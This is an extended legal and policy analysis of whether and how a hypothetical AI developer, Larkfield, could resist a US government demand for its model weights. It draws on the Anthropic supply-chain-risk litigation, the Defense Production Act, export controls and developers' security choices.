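In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. Lawyers questioned whether this complied with the fee rule and with the Constitution's ban on taxing exports, but no court is known to have ruled on it. The companies had little reason to sue because they wanted the sales, and Larkfield might decide not to sue for the same reason.

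The constitutional ban on export taxes would probably be harder for Larkfield to use than the fee rule. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo was an unlawful tax, because it did not match the cost of the harbour services exporters used. A deposit of weights would provide no service to Larkfield, but the company would have to persuade a court that a demand for a file is a tax and that weights sent over the internet are "Articles".

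### Weights for a defence contract

The government's position is strongest when it is the buyer. If the Pentagon wants a model it can run on its own network, it is buying a copy of the weights. Larkfield can refuse to bid, and if it agrees to the price, the sale is hard to call a taking.

The Pentagon's legal position would be weaker if the deposit had little to do with the purchase. Suppose it offered Larkfield a small logistics contract only if the company deposited the weights of every model it trains for the next ten years. Larkfield could compare this with the HIV funding case, because officials would be using a contract to control matters outside it. But that case was about speech, and courts usually hold companies to the commercial terms they accept, so Larkfield could not count on a court to release it from the condition.

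Procurement law would probably protect a company better. Besides the DFARS rule on commercial software, a statute generally bars officials from requiring a company to give up rights in technical data it paid to develop in order to win a contract, though the statute has exceptions. Both protections depend on how a court classifies weights. They also concern rights more than physical delivery, so officials could still ask for a copy of the weights that they would have only narrow permission to use.

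The Pentagon could also threaten to end an existing contract unless Larkfield deposits its weights. The government can normally end a contract for its own convenience and pay the company's costs. Larkfield would have clearer constitutional protection if the threat was really a response to its public statements, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech.

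### Weights for a data-centre permit

Suppose Larkfield wants to build a data centre on its own land and needs a federal permit to fill part of a wetland. The Army Corps of Engineers, part of the Defense Department, issues these permits and could ask Larkfield to build a smaller site or restore a wetland nearby. It could not lawfully ask for the model weights, because they have nothing to do with the wetland.

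An Army Corps of Engineers permit conditioned on custody of the weights is the easiest of the three cases, because it is a land-use permit and *Nollan* and *Dolan* apply directly. The Corps' own regulations would also forbid the condition, since they require permit conditions to be "directly related to the impacts of the proposal" and appropriate to the scale of those impacts. Officials could argue that a data centre running a dangerous model has effects far beyond its land, but Congress gave the Corps its permitting power to protect water.

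State and local governments issue many of the other permits a data centre needs, and federal officials cannot simply order them to add a deposit condition. The federal government has more freedom when it owns the site. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its properties for private AI data centres, and it could argue that it is bargaining as a landlord with any company that wants to lease one. It could justify strict security rules for weights stored there more easily than a demand for its own copy, because a theft from its site would directly concern it.

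## The lawsuit: courts, timing and remedies

Larkfield needs a judge to act before the order's 72-hour deadline, because officials could copy the weights in under an hour and a victory months later might be worth little. A developer has more time when the government attaches a condition to a licence, since it can turn down the licence and argue about the condition later.

### The first 72 hours

When the order arrives, Larkfield's lawyers should ask officials in writing which law authorizes it and who will enforce it. An order that cites no statute carries no penalty, so Larkfield could decline and wait. If officials replace it with a DPA order, wilfully refusing to comply would be a crime. Larkfield could ask Commerce for an exception, but under the DPA regulation it would have to keep complying while Commerce considers the request, unless Commerce agrees otherwise in writing.

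The steel companies complied under protest in 1952 and sued at once. A judge refused them a temporary restraining order the next day. Another judge granted a preliminary injunction on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended it the same day, so the government still held the mills when the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after the seizure. Complying under protest would be much worse for Larkfield than it was for the steel companies, which got back mills that worked as before, because Larkfield could not recover the secrecy of its weights.

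The company would do better to sue before the deadline and ask for a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within hours and, in urgent cases, before the government has replied. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. It keeps things as they are until the judge has heard both sides on a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends.

Larkfield could also offer to deposit an encrypted copy of the weights with a neutral custodian and give the key to the court. That would answer any claim that the company might delete or hide the weights, and a cautious judge could order this instead of delivery to the government.

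Whoever loses can ask an appeals court to intervene, and then the Supreme Court. If a judge refused the injunction, officials could have the file within an hour, so Larkfield should ask in advance for any ruling against it to take effect a day or two later. If Larkfield wins, the government will probably ask for the injunction to be paused while it appeals, and the company should oppose even a short pause.

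### Why copying is hard to undo

A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without one, how the hardships to each side compare, and where the public interest lies. When the government is the defendant, courts treat the last two as one. The four-part test comes from the leading case, Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), in which the Supreme Court deferred to the military and let the Navy continue sonar training that environmental groups said would harm whales.

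Harm is irreparable if money paid later cannot make up for it. Courts often say that a trade secret, once lost, is lost forever. The government would answer that giving a secret to officials who must keep it does not make it public, and that a court can order them to delete their copy. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in Church of Scientology v. United States (1992), after the IRS had obtained tapes that the church wanted to protect. The Court let the church's appeal continue because a judge could still order the IRS to return or destroy its copies, but accepted that no court could erase what the agents had learned. Larkfield's lawsuit would likewise survive delivery of the weights, but the court could then grant only a partial remedy.

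Officials can do more with weights than with tapes. They could retrain the model, or use its outputs to train another one. Deleting the original file would leave the new model in place, and Larkfield would struggle to prove where it came from. The company's staff could not search a classified network for copies, so the judge would have to rely on sworn statements from the people who had taken the weights.

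The FBI has made the same argument as Larkfield. In 1979, after a judge ordered the FBI to give a newspaper records of illegal eavesdropping, an appeals court suspended the order because disclosure would permanently destroy the records' confidentiality. By contrast, if a judge wrongly blocks the transfer of Larkfield's weights, the Pentagon can keep buying the service and collect the copy a few weeks later. The government's best answer is that troops in combat might not be able to wait.

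The government could also argue that Larkfield can sue for compensation. That is a strong answer to a takings claim, but not to a claim that the order was unlawful, because a company may recover nothing for an order that no law authorised. To use the argument against a claim of unlawfulness, the government's lawyers would have to accept that the government would pay compensation, which they might be reluctant to do.

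### Which court

| Court | What it decides | Can it stop a transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court | Whether an order breaks a statute or the Constitution | Yes |
| Court of Federal Claims | Compensation and contract claims | No |
| Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as the first court | Exclusions under a 2018 supply-chain law | It can suspend an exclusion, but the law does not cover demands for weights |

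Larkfield would start in a district court, probably in California if it has its headquarters there. Judges in the western states may grant an injunction when a case raises serious questions and the hardship falls much more heavily on the company. That standard suits this dispute because nobody can reverse a transfer of the weights.

The government might argue that the dispute is about Larkfield's defence contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. Larkfield should therefore base its case on statutes and the Constitution. That response would be weaker if the Pentagon relied on a contract term, such as a deferred-ordering clause. The standard disputes clause also requires a contractor to keep performing while a dispute is pending.

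### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's suits over its designation as a supply-chain risk are the best recent evidence of how courts handle this kind of dispute. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. He made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March.

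The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems when "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges to a FASCSA exclusion go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed both there and in a California district court on 9 March.

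In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims:

- Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit it.
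- Hegseth had no statutory power to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic, as the government conceded.
- He had not explained why less intrusive measures would fail, as section 3252 requires.
- Anthropic received no notice or chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process.
- The government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment.

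Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had no constitutional authority for his directive. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, and on 8 April three judges refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while they considered it. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it might be unable to recover its lost income. But the judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war.

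On 25 September the panel upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that he excused the lack of earlier notice because the war with Iran began within days. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticised it. Judge Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

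The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. These may differ partly because Lin was also judging the ban on all commercial dealings, which a failed contract negotiation does not explain. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from defence work, which follows more naturally from a refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms.

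At the start of December 2026, the FASCSA exclusion was still in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocked the section 3252 designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and no decision is known. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. But the court has just declined to revisit a ruling that favoured the administration on fast-track deportations, according to Lotshaw (2026), *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*. That refusal is weak evidence about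 Anthropic's chances, because four of the judges thought later disclosures had made the facts of the deportation case out of date.

### From exclusion to a demand for weights

Neither court decided whether the government can demand weights. The Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic accepted that it could. Even Thayer (2026), a critic of Lin's ruling, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, a choice that a demand for weights would remove.

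The D.C. Circuit's main reason for refusing to suspend the exclusion would not apply to Larkfield, because an injunction protecting its weights would not force the military to use anything. But the injunction would deny the military something officials said they needed, and the same judges might consider that worse.

In the California case, Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A developer in that position has already lost most practical control over that copy, so it would find it harder to argue that one more copy would cause irreparable harm. But neither court considered whether the Pentagon could copy or retrain the installed model.

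Lin counted it against the government that Hegseth's DPA threat was in tension with the designation. If officials designated Larkfield a risk and then ordered it to hand over the same model for military use, its lawyers could argue that the stated reason for one of the two decisions must be false.

### Presidents, secret evidence and deference

The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing federal agencies, does not cover the president, and judges are very reluctant to issue an injunction against him personally. Larkfield would instead sue the defence secretary, as the steel companies sued the commerce secretary. Anthropic did not sue Trump either, and Lin directed her ruling at the agencies that carried out his instructions.

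A more serious obstacle is *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a statute. Lin relied on it when she rejected Anthropic's claim about Trump's directive. *Dalton* should not block a challenge to the original order against Larkfield, because that order cites no statute and the government would have to rely on the Constitution alone, as it did in the steel case. If the president cited the DPA, the government would invoke *Dalton*, and Larkfield could point to the tariff case, where the Court did decide whether IEEPA authorised a president's orders. An order from Commerce would be easier to challenge, because the Administrative Procedure Act applies to Commerce.

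The government can show a judge classified evidence without showing it to the other side, which IEEPA expressly allows. In a few cases the government can claim that evidence is a state secret, which prevents even the judge from using it in the ruling. But Lin noted that officials must normally disclose their unclassified grounds before labelling an organisation a security risk, unless they have a specific reason for urgency.

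Secrecy would make technical mistakes harder to catch. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memorandum, which suggested that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's staff swore that it could not, and the government dropped the claim. If the memorandum had been classified, the judge might not have heard from anyone who could correct it. Larkfield should therefore ask for an unclassified summary of any classified evidence, and for permission to have a lawyer and an engineer with security clearance read the rest.

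Judges also defer to officials' predictions about security. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Judge Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all. Judges would probably be similarly reluctant to question a claim that the armed forces urgently need a model. But they decide for themselves what the DPA's words mean, so Larkfield should argue about the statute and largely avoid disputing the Pentagon's military needs.

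### Free-speech claims

Larkfield might also argue that its weights are speech, though Mark and Scher think courts would probably disagree. The 1999 encryption ruling they rely on protected source code because programmers read and write it to exchange ideas, and people do not read billions of numbers that way.

The argument that weights are speech has some support. In 2001 a different appeals court wrote that a novel would still be speech if its author wrote it entirely in ones and zeros. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models represent ideas. But the same court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. The argument is also weaker for Larkfield than for a developer that publishes its models, since Larkfield keeps its weights secret and communicates nothing by doing so.

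Even if weights were speech, handing a copy to the Pentagon would probably not count as compelled speech. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the government could require law schools to admit military recruiters, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' message for the schools' own. Similarly, nobody would think a file on a Pentagon server was a statement by Larkfield. The company could answer that free speech includes a right not to publish, as the Court said in 1985 in a case about President Ford's unpublished memoirs. But courts regularly make people hand over private letters and diaries in lawsuits despite this right.

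Larkfield would have a stronger case against forced retraining because its employees would have to make something new. To change what a model refuses, they might write examples of answers they think it should not give. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. Anthropic told Lin's court that removing its limits on Claude would "contradict our deeply held values".

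The government would argue that a model's refusal to follow a military command is a product defect, not an opinion. The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports this argument slightly, because the majority treated Anthropic's training choices as changes to how a product works, although it wasn't deciding whether those choices were speech. The result may depend on the task. An order to make a model calculate flight paths looks like a product specification, while an order to make it praise government policy looks like compelled speech.

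A retaliation claim avoids this debate because it rests on what the company said in public, regardless of the status of its weights. Larkfield would need evidence of the government's motive, such as Lin had in Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance" and a memorandum complaining about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A developer that had never criticised the government would have no such claim. The D.C. Circuit's decision also shows that judges may attribute the same events to an ordinary commercial dispute.

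### Stopping the transfer and recovering money

The claims below are ordered from the quickest way to stop a transfer to the slowest. The times are estimates, and a judge could take longer.

| Claim | How soon it could stop a transfer | What it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| No law authorises the order | Hours to days | Nothing |
| The wrong official acted, or officials skipped a required step | Hours to days, but officials can correct the fault and try again | Nothing |
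| The company had no notice or hearing | Days, though it may only delay the transfer | Nothing |
| The order is retaliation for criticism | Days to weeks, with evidence of motive | Probably nothing |
| The order compels speech | Weeks for retraining; unlikely to stop a copy | Nothing |
| The government broke a contract | Rarely | Losses from the breach |
| The government took property | Almost never | The market value of what the company lost |

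Ranking the claims by how much money they could bring Larkfield nearly reverses the order. A takings claim could be worth the most. A contract claim comes next, because it usually covers only what Larkfield lost under that contract. The claims most likely to let Larkfield keep the weights would bring it no damages.

Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, the Court of Federal Claims must dismiss Larkfield's claim if the company already has a lawsuit over the same facts pending in another court. Larkfield would therefore normally go to the district court first to try to stop the transfer, then sue for money once that case was over. It has six years to file the money claim.

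## How the threat of compulsion affects developers' security choices

Larkfield might wish it had avoided a lawsuit even if it won. A developer that fears an order can offer officials a smaller concession in advance, and officials who doubt their own legal position have good reason to accept. Baker (2021) gives covid vaccines as an example in *A DPA for the 21st Century*. He thinks the Biden administration got most of what it wanted on vaccine production by consulting companies and prioritising contracts, without using the DPA's allocation power.

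Developers and the government also both have reasons to stay out of court. Baker expects companies to challenge new uses of the DPA on at least six grounds, including free speech and the argument that a power unused for so long no longer exists. But he warns that a lawsuit can expose a company's trade secrets, either in court or through press coverage. A defeat for the government would show all other developers that they could ignore the same threat.

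### How much a developer should concede

A small model shows how an untested power can affect a developer's decisions. Let p be the chance that the government issues an order for a copy of the weights, and q the chance that a court stops the order in time. Let L be the developer's loss if it has to comply, and c its legal costs. A developer that refuses to make a deal expects to lose

p × ((1 − q) × L + c)

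It should accept a voluntary arrangement that costs less than this.

Suppose L, the loss from giving up a copy, is 100, so that every other cost is a percentage of it. Larkfield thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an order and a 60 per cent chance that a court would stop it in time, and expects legal costs of 5. If the order comes, Larkfield's expected loss is 40 per cent of 100, or 40, and the legal costs bring this to 45. Because there is only a 20 per cent chance of an order, Larkfield should concede up to 9. If it were 90 per cent sure of stopping the order, the limit would be 3. Officials can therefore get three times as much from Larkfield when the law is unclear, even if no judge ever rules.

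Both limits are far below 100. Even if Larkfield were certain to receive the order, it should concede no more than 45, so it should not hand over a copy just to avoid a demand for one. It might agree to testing on its own servers.

An official who wants the weights may get further by threatening to freeze Larkfield's sales than by threatening to take the weights. By the estimate in the discussion of takings, losing all future earnings would cost Larkfield about ten times as much as giving up a copy. If officials threatened a permanent ban on the model and the other numbers stayed the same, Larkfield would do better to hand over a copy once it thought the chance of a ban was above about 25 per cent.

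In the model, a deal ends the threat. If a deal only cut the chance of an order from 20 to 10 per cent, it would be worth 4.5 to Larkfield instead of 9. A concession might even encourage officials to ask for more.

It also leaves out losses that occur before a court rules. If Larkfield lost 20 in sales while waiting for a ruling, its limit in the 90 per cent case would rise from 3 to 7. Compensation would reduce L. Help against hackers or a new government contract might make a deal worthwhile even without a threat. Nobody knows p or q, and both may depend on how well the company gets on with the administration.

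### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

The pre-release review comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners.

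The order makes this access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections. But it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. If an official leaked what he learned about Larkfield's model, the company could not sue under the order. Larkfield would need the same protections in a signed agreement.

Industry seems to have had some influence on the executive order's terms. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and that the final order cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow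 for the voluntary review.

Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to testing, signing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in early May. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), these allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* adds that the companies will reportedly supply models with reduced or disabled safeguards. It links the agreements to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and says they came a day after a report that the administration was considering tighter oversight. The timing is weak evidence that the companies were responding to that report, because they are unlikely to have negotiated such agreements in a day. They may, however, have known earlier what officials were planning.

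The framework that agencies wrote under the June order was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner listed as an open question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, participants have accepted a partial freeze that outsiders cannot examine. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

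On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and keep it from hacking other systems
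- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

None of the four layers gives officials a copy of the weights or specifies how a company must store them. The accord also has no legal force, although its text says that codifying the steps later "may make sense". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

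Three weeks later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was much blunter. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and manages its relationship with developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said yes when an interviewer asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to manage that relationship. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and said the executive had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. He also claimed that the government had put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company's refusal to withdraw a model. In terms of the model above, he was telling developers that p is high and that their losses would begin before a judge could act.

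Michael also said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. That may have weakened his threat, because a company has less reason to make concessions that will not win back its lost business.

### Cooperation or licensing

The administration describes its approach as a partnership with industry. The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, officials contrast President Biden's top-down approach with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry". The order's text partly supports this description, because it states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

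The Center for American Progress criticises the result as de facto licensing, mainly because the June export directive came ten days after an order that ruled out mandatory licences. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that before the directive, senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the review framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

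OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for the critics. On 26 June the company said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told officials who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress cites an 8 July report that the administration had approved a broad release. But Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the limited launch a "short-term step" and the strongest path to broader availability. OpenAI may have believed that, and may also have been anxious to avoid Anthropic's treatment.

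"De facto licensing" fairly describes that launch, since OpenAI waited for approval that no statute required. But a licensing law would normally set a standard for approval and a process for appeal. OpenAI had neither, so the informal system gives officials more discretion than a formal one might. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and judicial review.

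### Cloud service, keys and copies

A developer can also prepare for a demand through its technical choices. If it offers its model only as a cloud service, officials who want the weights have to make someone deliver them, whereas they may need only the decryption keys if the developer has installed a copy on the government's machines.

OpenAI says it chose the first approach for classified work. When it announced its Pentagon agreement at the end of February, it said it would deploy its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and keep staff with security clearances involved. It explained that fully autonomous weapons would need models installed on local hardware, so its stated aim was to limit how the military used its models. The announcement did not settle who could copy the weights, which would depend on who controls the classified servers and the keys.

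Cloud-only service gives little protection against a freeze. Mondaq notes that the June letters treated providing access to a model as an export, which it calls a novel claim. Anthropic's control of its servers made the freeze easy to carry out, because the company could switch both models off for everyone in one evening.

If a developer holds its own encryption keys, officials have to go to it for a readable copy, and it can object before they get one. In the model, holding the keys raises q. Larkfield could require two senior employees to approve any use of the keys, so that an official could not obtain the weights by pressuring a single engineer.

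The risk of theft explains these precautions equally well. In 2024, OpenAI called for chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were loaded for use, to protect them from attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy such a large file. A two-terabyte file would take under half an hour to transfer at ten gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which is more than half of Larkfield's 72 hours. But Larkfield could not rely on the delay for long, since a judge could order it to lift the limit or copy the file onto a drive.

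Protection against theft can also make compulsion easier. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) recommended that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. This gives thieves fewer targets, but it would also help officials find every copy if they wanted exclusive custody. Hiding spare copies would make that search harder but would give thieves more targets. Moving copies abroad would not put them beyond an American court's reach while the developer controlled them, and could require an export licence or expose them to a foreign government's demands.

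Publishing the weights would make an order for a copy pointless, but it could cost Larkfield most of the $6 billion it expects to earn. Giving the Pentagon a copy would cost it $585 million by the earlier estimate, including the risk of a leak. Publication would also mean that criminals could use the model without its filters. A developer that publishes weights probably has reasons other than avoiding an order, such as attracting users or supporting research. If Larkfield threatened to publish in response to an order, officials would have a strong argument for an immediate freeze.

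### The home government in security policies

Published security policies mostly concern theft. The policy Anthropic applied in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders from stealing weights. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, because its defences could not reliably resist them. The RAND report defines five security levels, the highest of which should withstand the best operations of the most capable states. Both classify attackers by skill and resources rather than nationality, so neither treats the American government as a special threat or a trusted exception.

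Security measures that stop hackers don't protect a developer from a valid order to hand over its weights, and a developer that promised to resist such an order would be promising to commit contempt. But a developer's policy can specify who must read a demand and check its legal basis before anyone accesses the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on government requests for user data. A developer could similarly report demands for weights when the law allows, which would make it harder to keep government pressure secret.

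The public evidence ties government pressure to decisions about release and testing much more closely than to decisions about custody.

| Developer's choice | Evidence of government pressure | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits its launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI said officials asked it to | It expected this to bring a broad release sooner |
| Anthropic adds a filter and promises more access | Commerce then lifted its export controls | Anthropic says some of the work was already under way |
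| Three companies agree to testing in May | Mostly timing | Outside tests can find dangerous flaws |
| Six companies sign the accord | Officials could regulate instead | The promises cost little, and executives had asked for a slower pace |
| Cloud-only service | None made public | Revenue and control over use |
| Encryption and limits on copying | None made public | Theft |

### Security and candour

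Supporters of a tough approach could argue that the threat makes models safer. A developer that wants to avoid an order has a reason to fix flaws before officials find them, and Anthropic trained a new filter within weeks of the export directive. A government that could never act would also struggle to get the attention of companies racing to release products.

But the filter changed what the model would answer and did nothing to protect the weights. Pressure tends to produce improvements officials can see, such as a filter or an audit report, but weight security is hard to judge from outside. Officials who want stronger weight security would do better to ask for it specifically and offer help, such as intelligence about foreign hackers.

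The opposing argument is that threats make companies less willing to cooperate. The Cato Institute argues that blacklisting Anthropic would show many other companies what the government is willing to do to force changes on them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that private companies began moving away from Anthropic's tools within days of the designation. A developer that saw this might avoid defence work or agree to whatever the Pentagon wanted.

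Developers have signed more agreements with the government since February, not fewer. This counts against the claim that threats stop formal cooperation, but signatures do not show how candid the companies are. Under the June order, a developer that asks whether its model is covered alerts the government to what the model can do. If officials might respond with a freeze, the developer has a reason to ask later or to test the model less thoroughly. Either would deprive the government of the early warning the review should provide, and would be hard for anyone outside the companies to detect.

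Threats may also lead Congress to limit the government's powers. In February, Senators Warren and Kim objected to using the DPA against Anthropic. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they said Congress passed the Act to mobilise resources for emergencies and national security. Warren is the senior Democrat on the committee that handles the Act's renewal, so she is well placed to seek limits on it.

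The argument that threats make developers less candid seems stronger than the argument that they improve weight security, although there is little direct evidence for either. Officials could reduce the loss of candour by publishing the framework and promising in writing not to use a developer's disclosures under it as grounds for demanding its weights. With that promise, Larkfield could report a dangerous capability without raising its own estimate of p.
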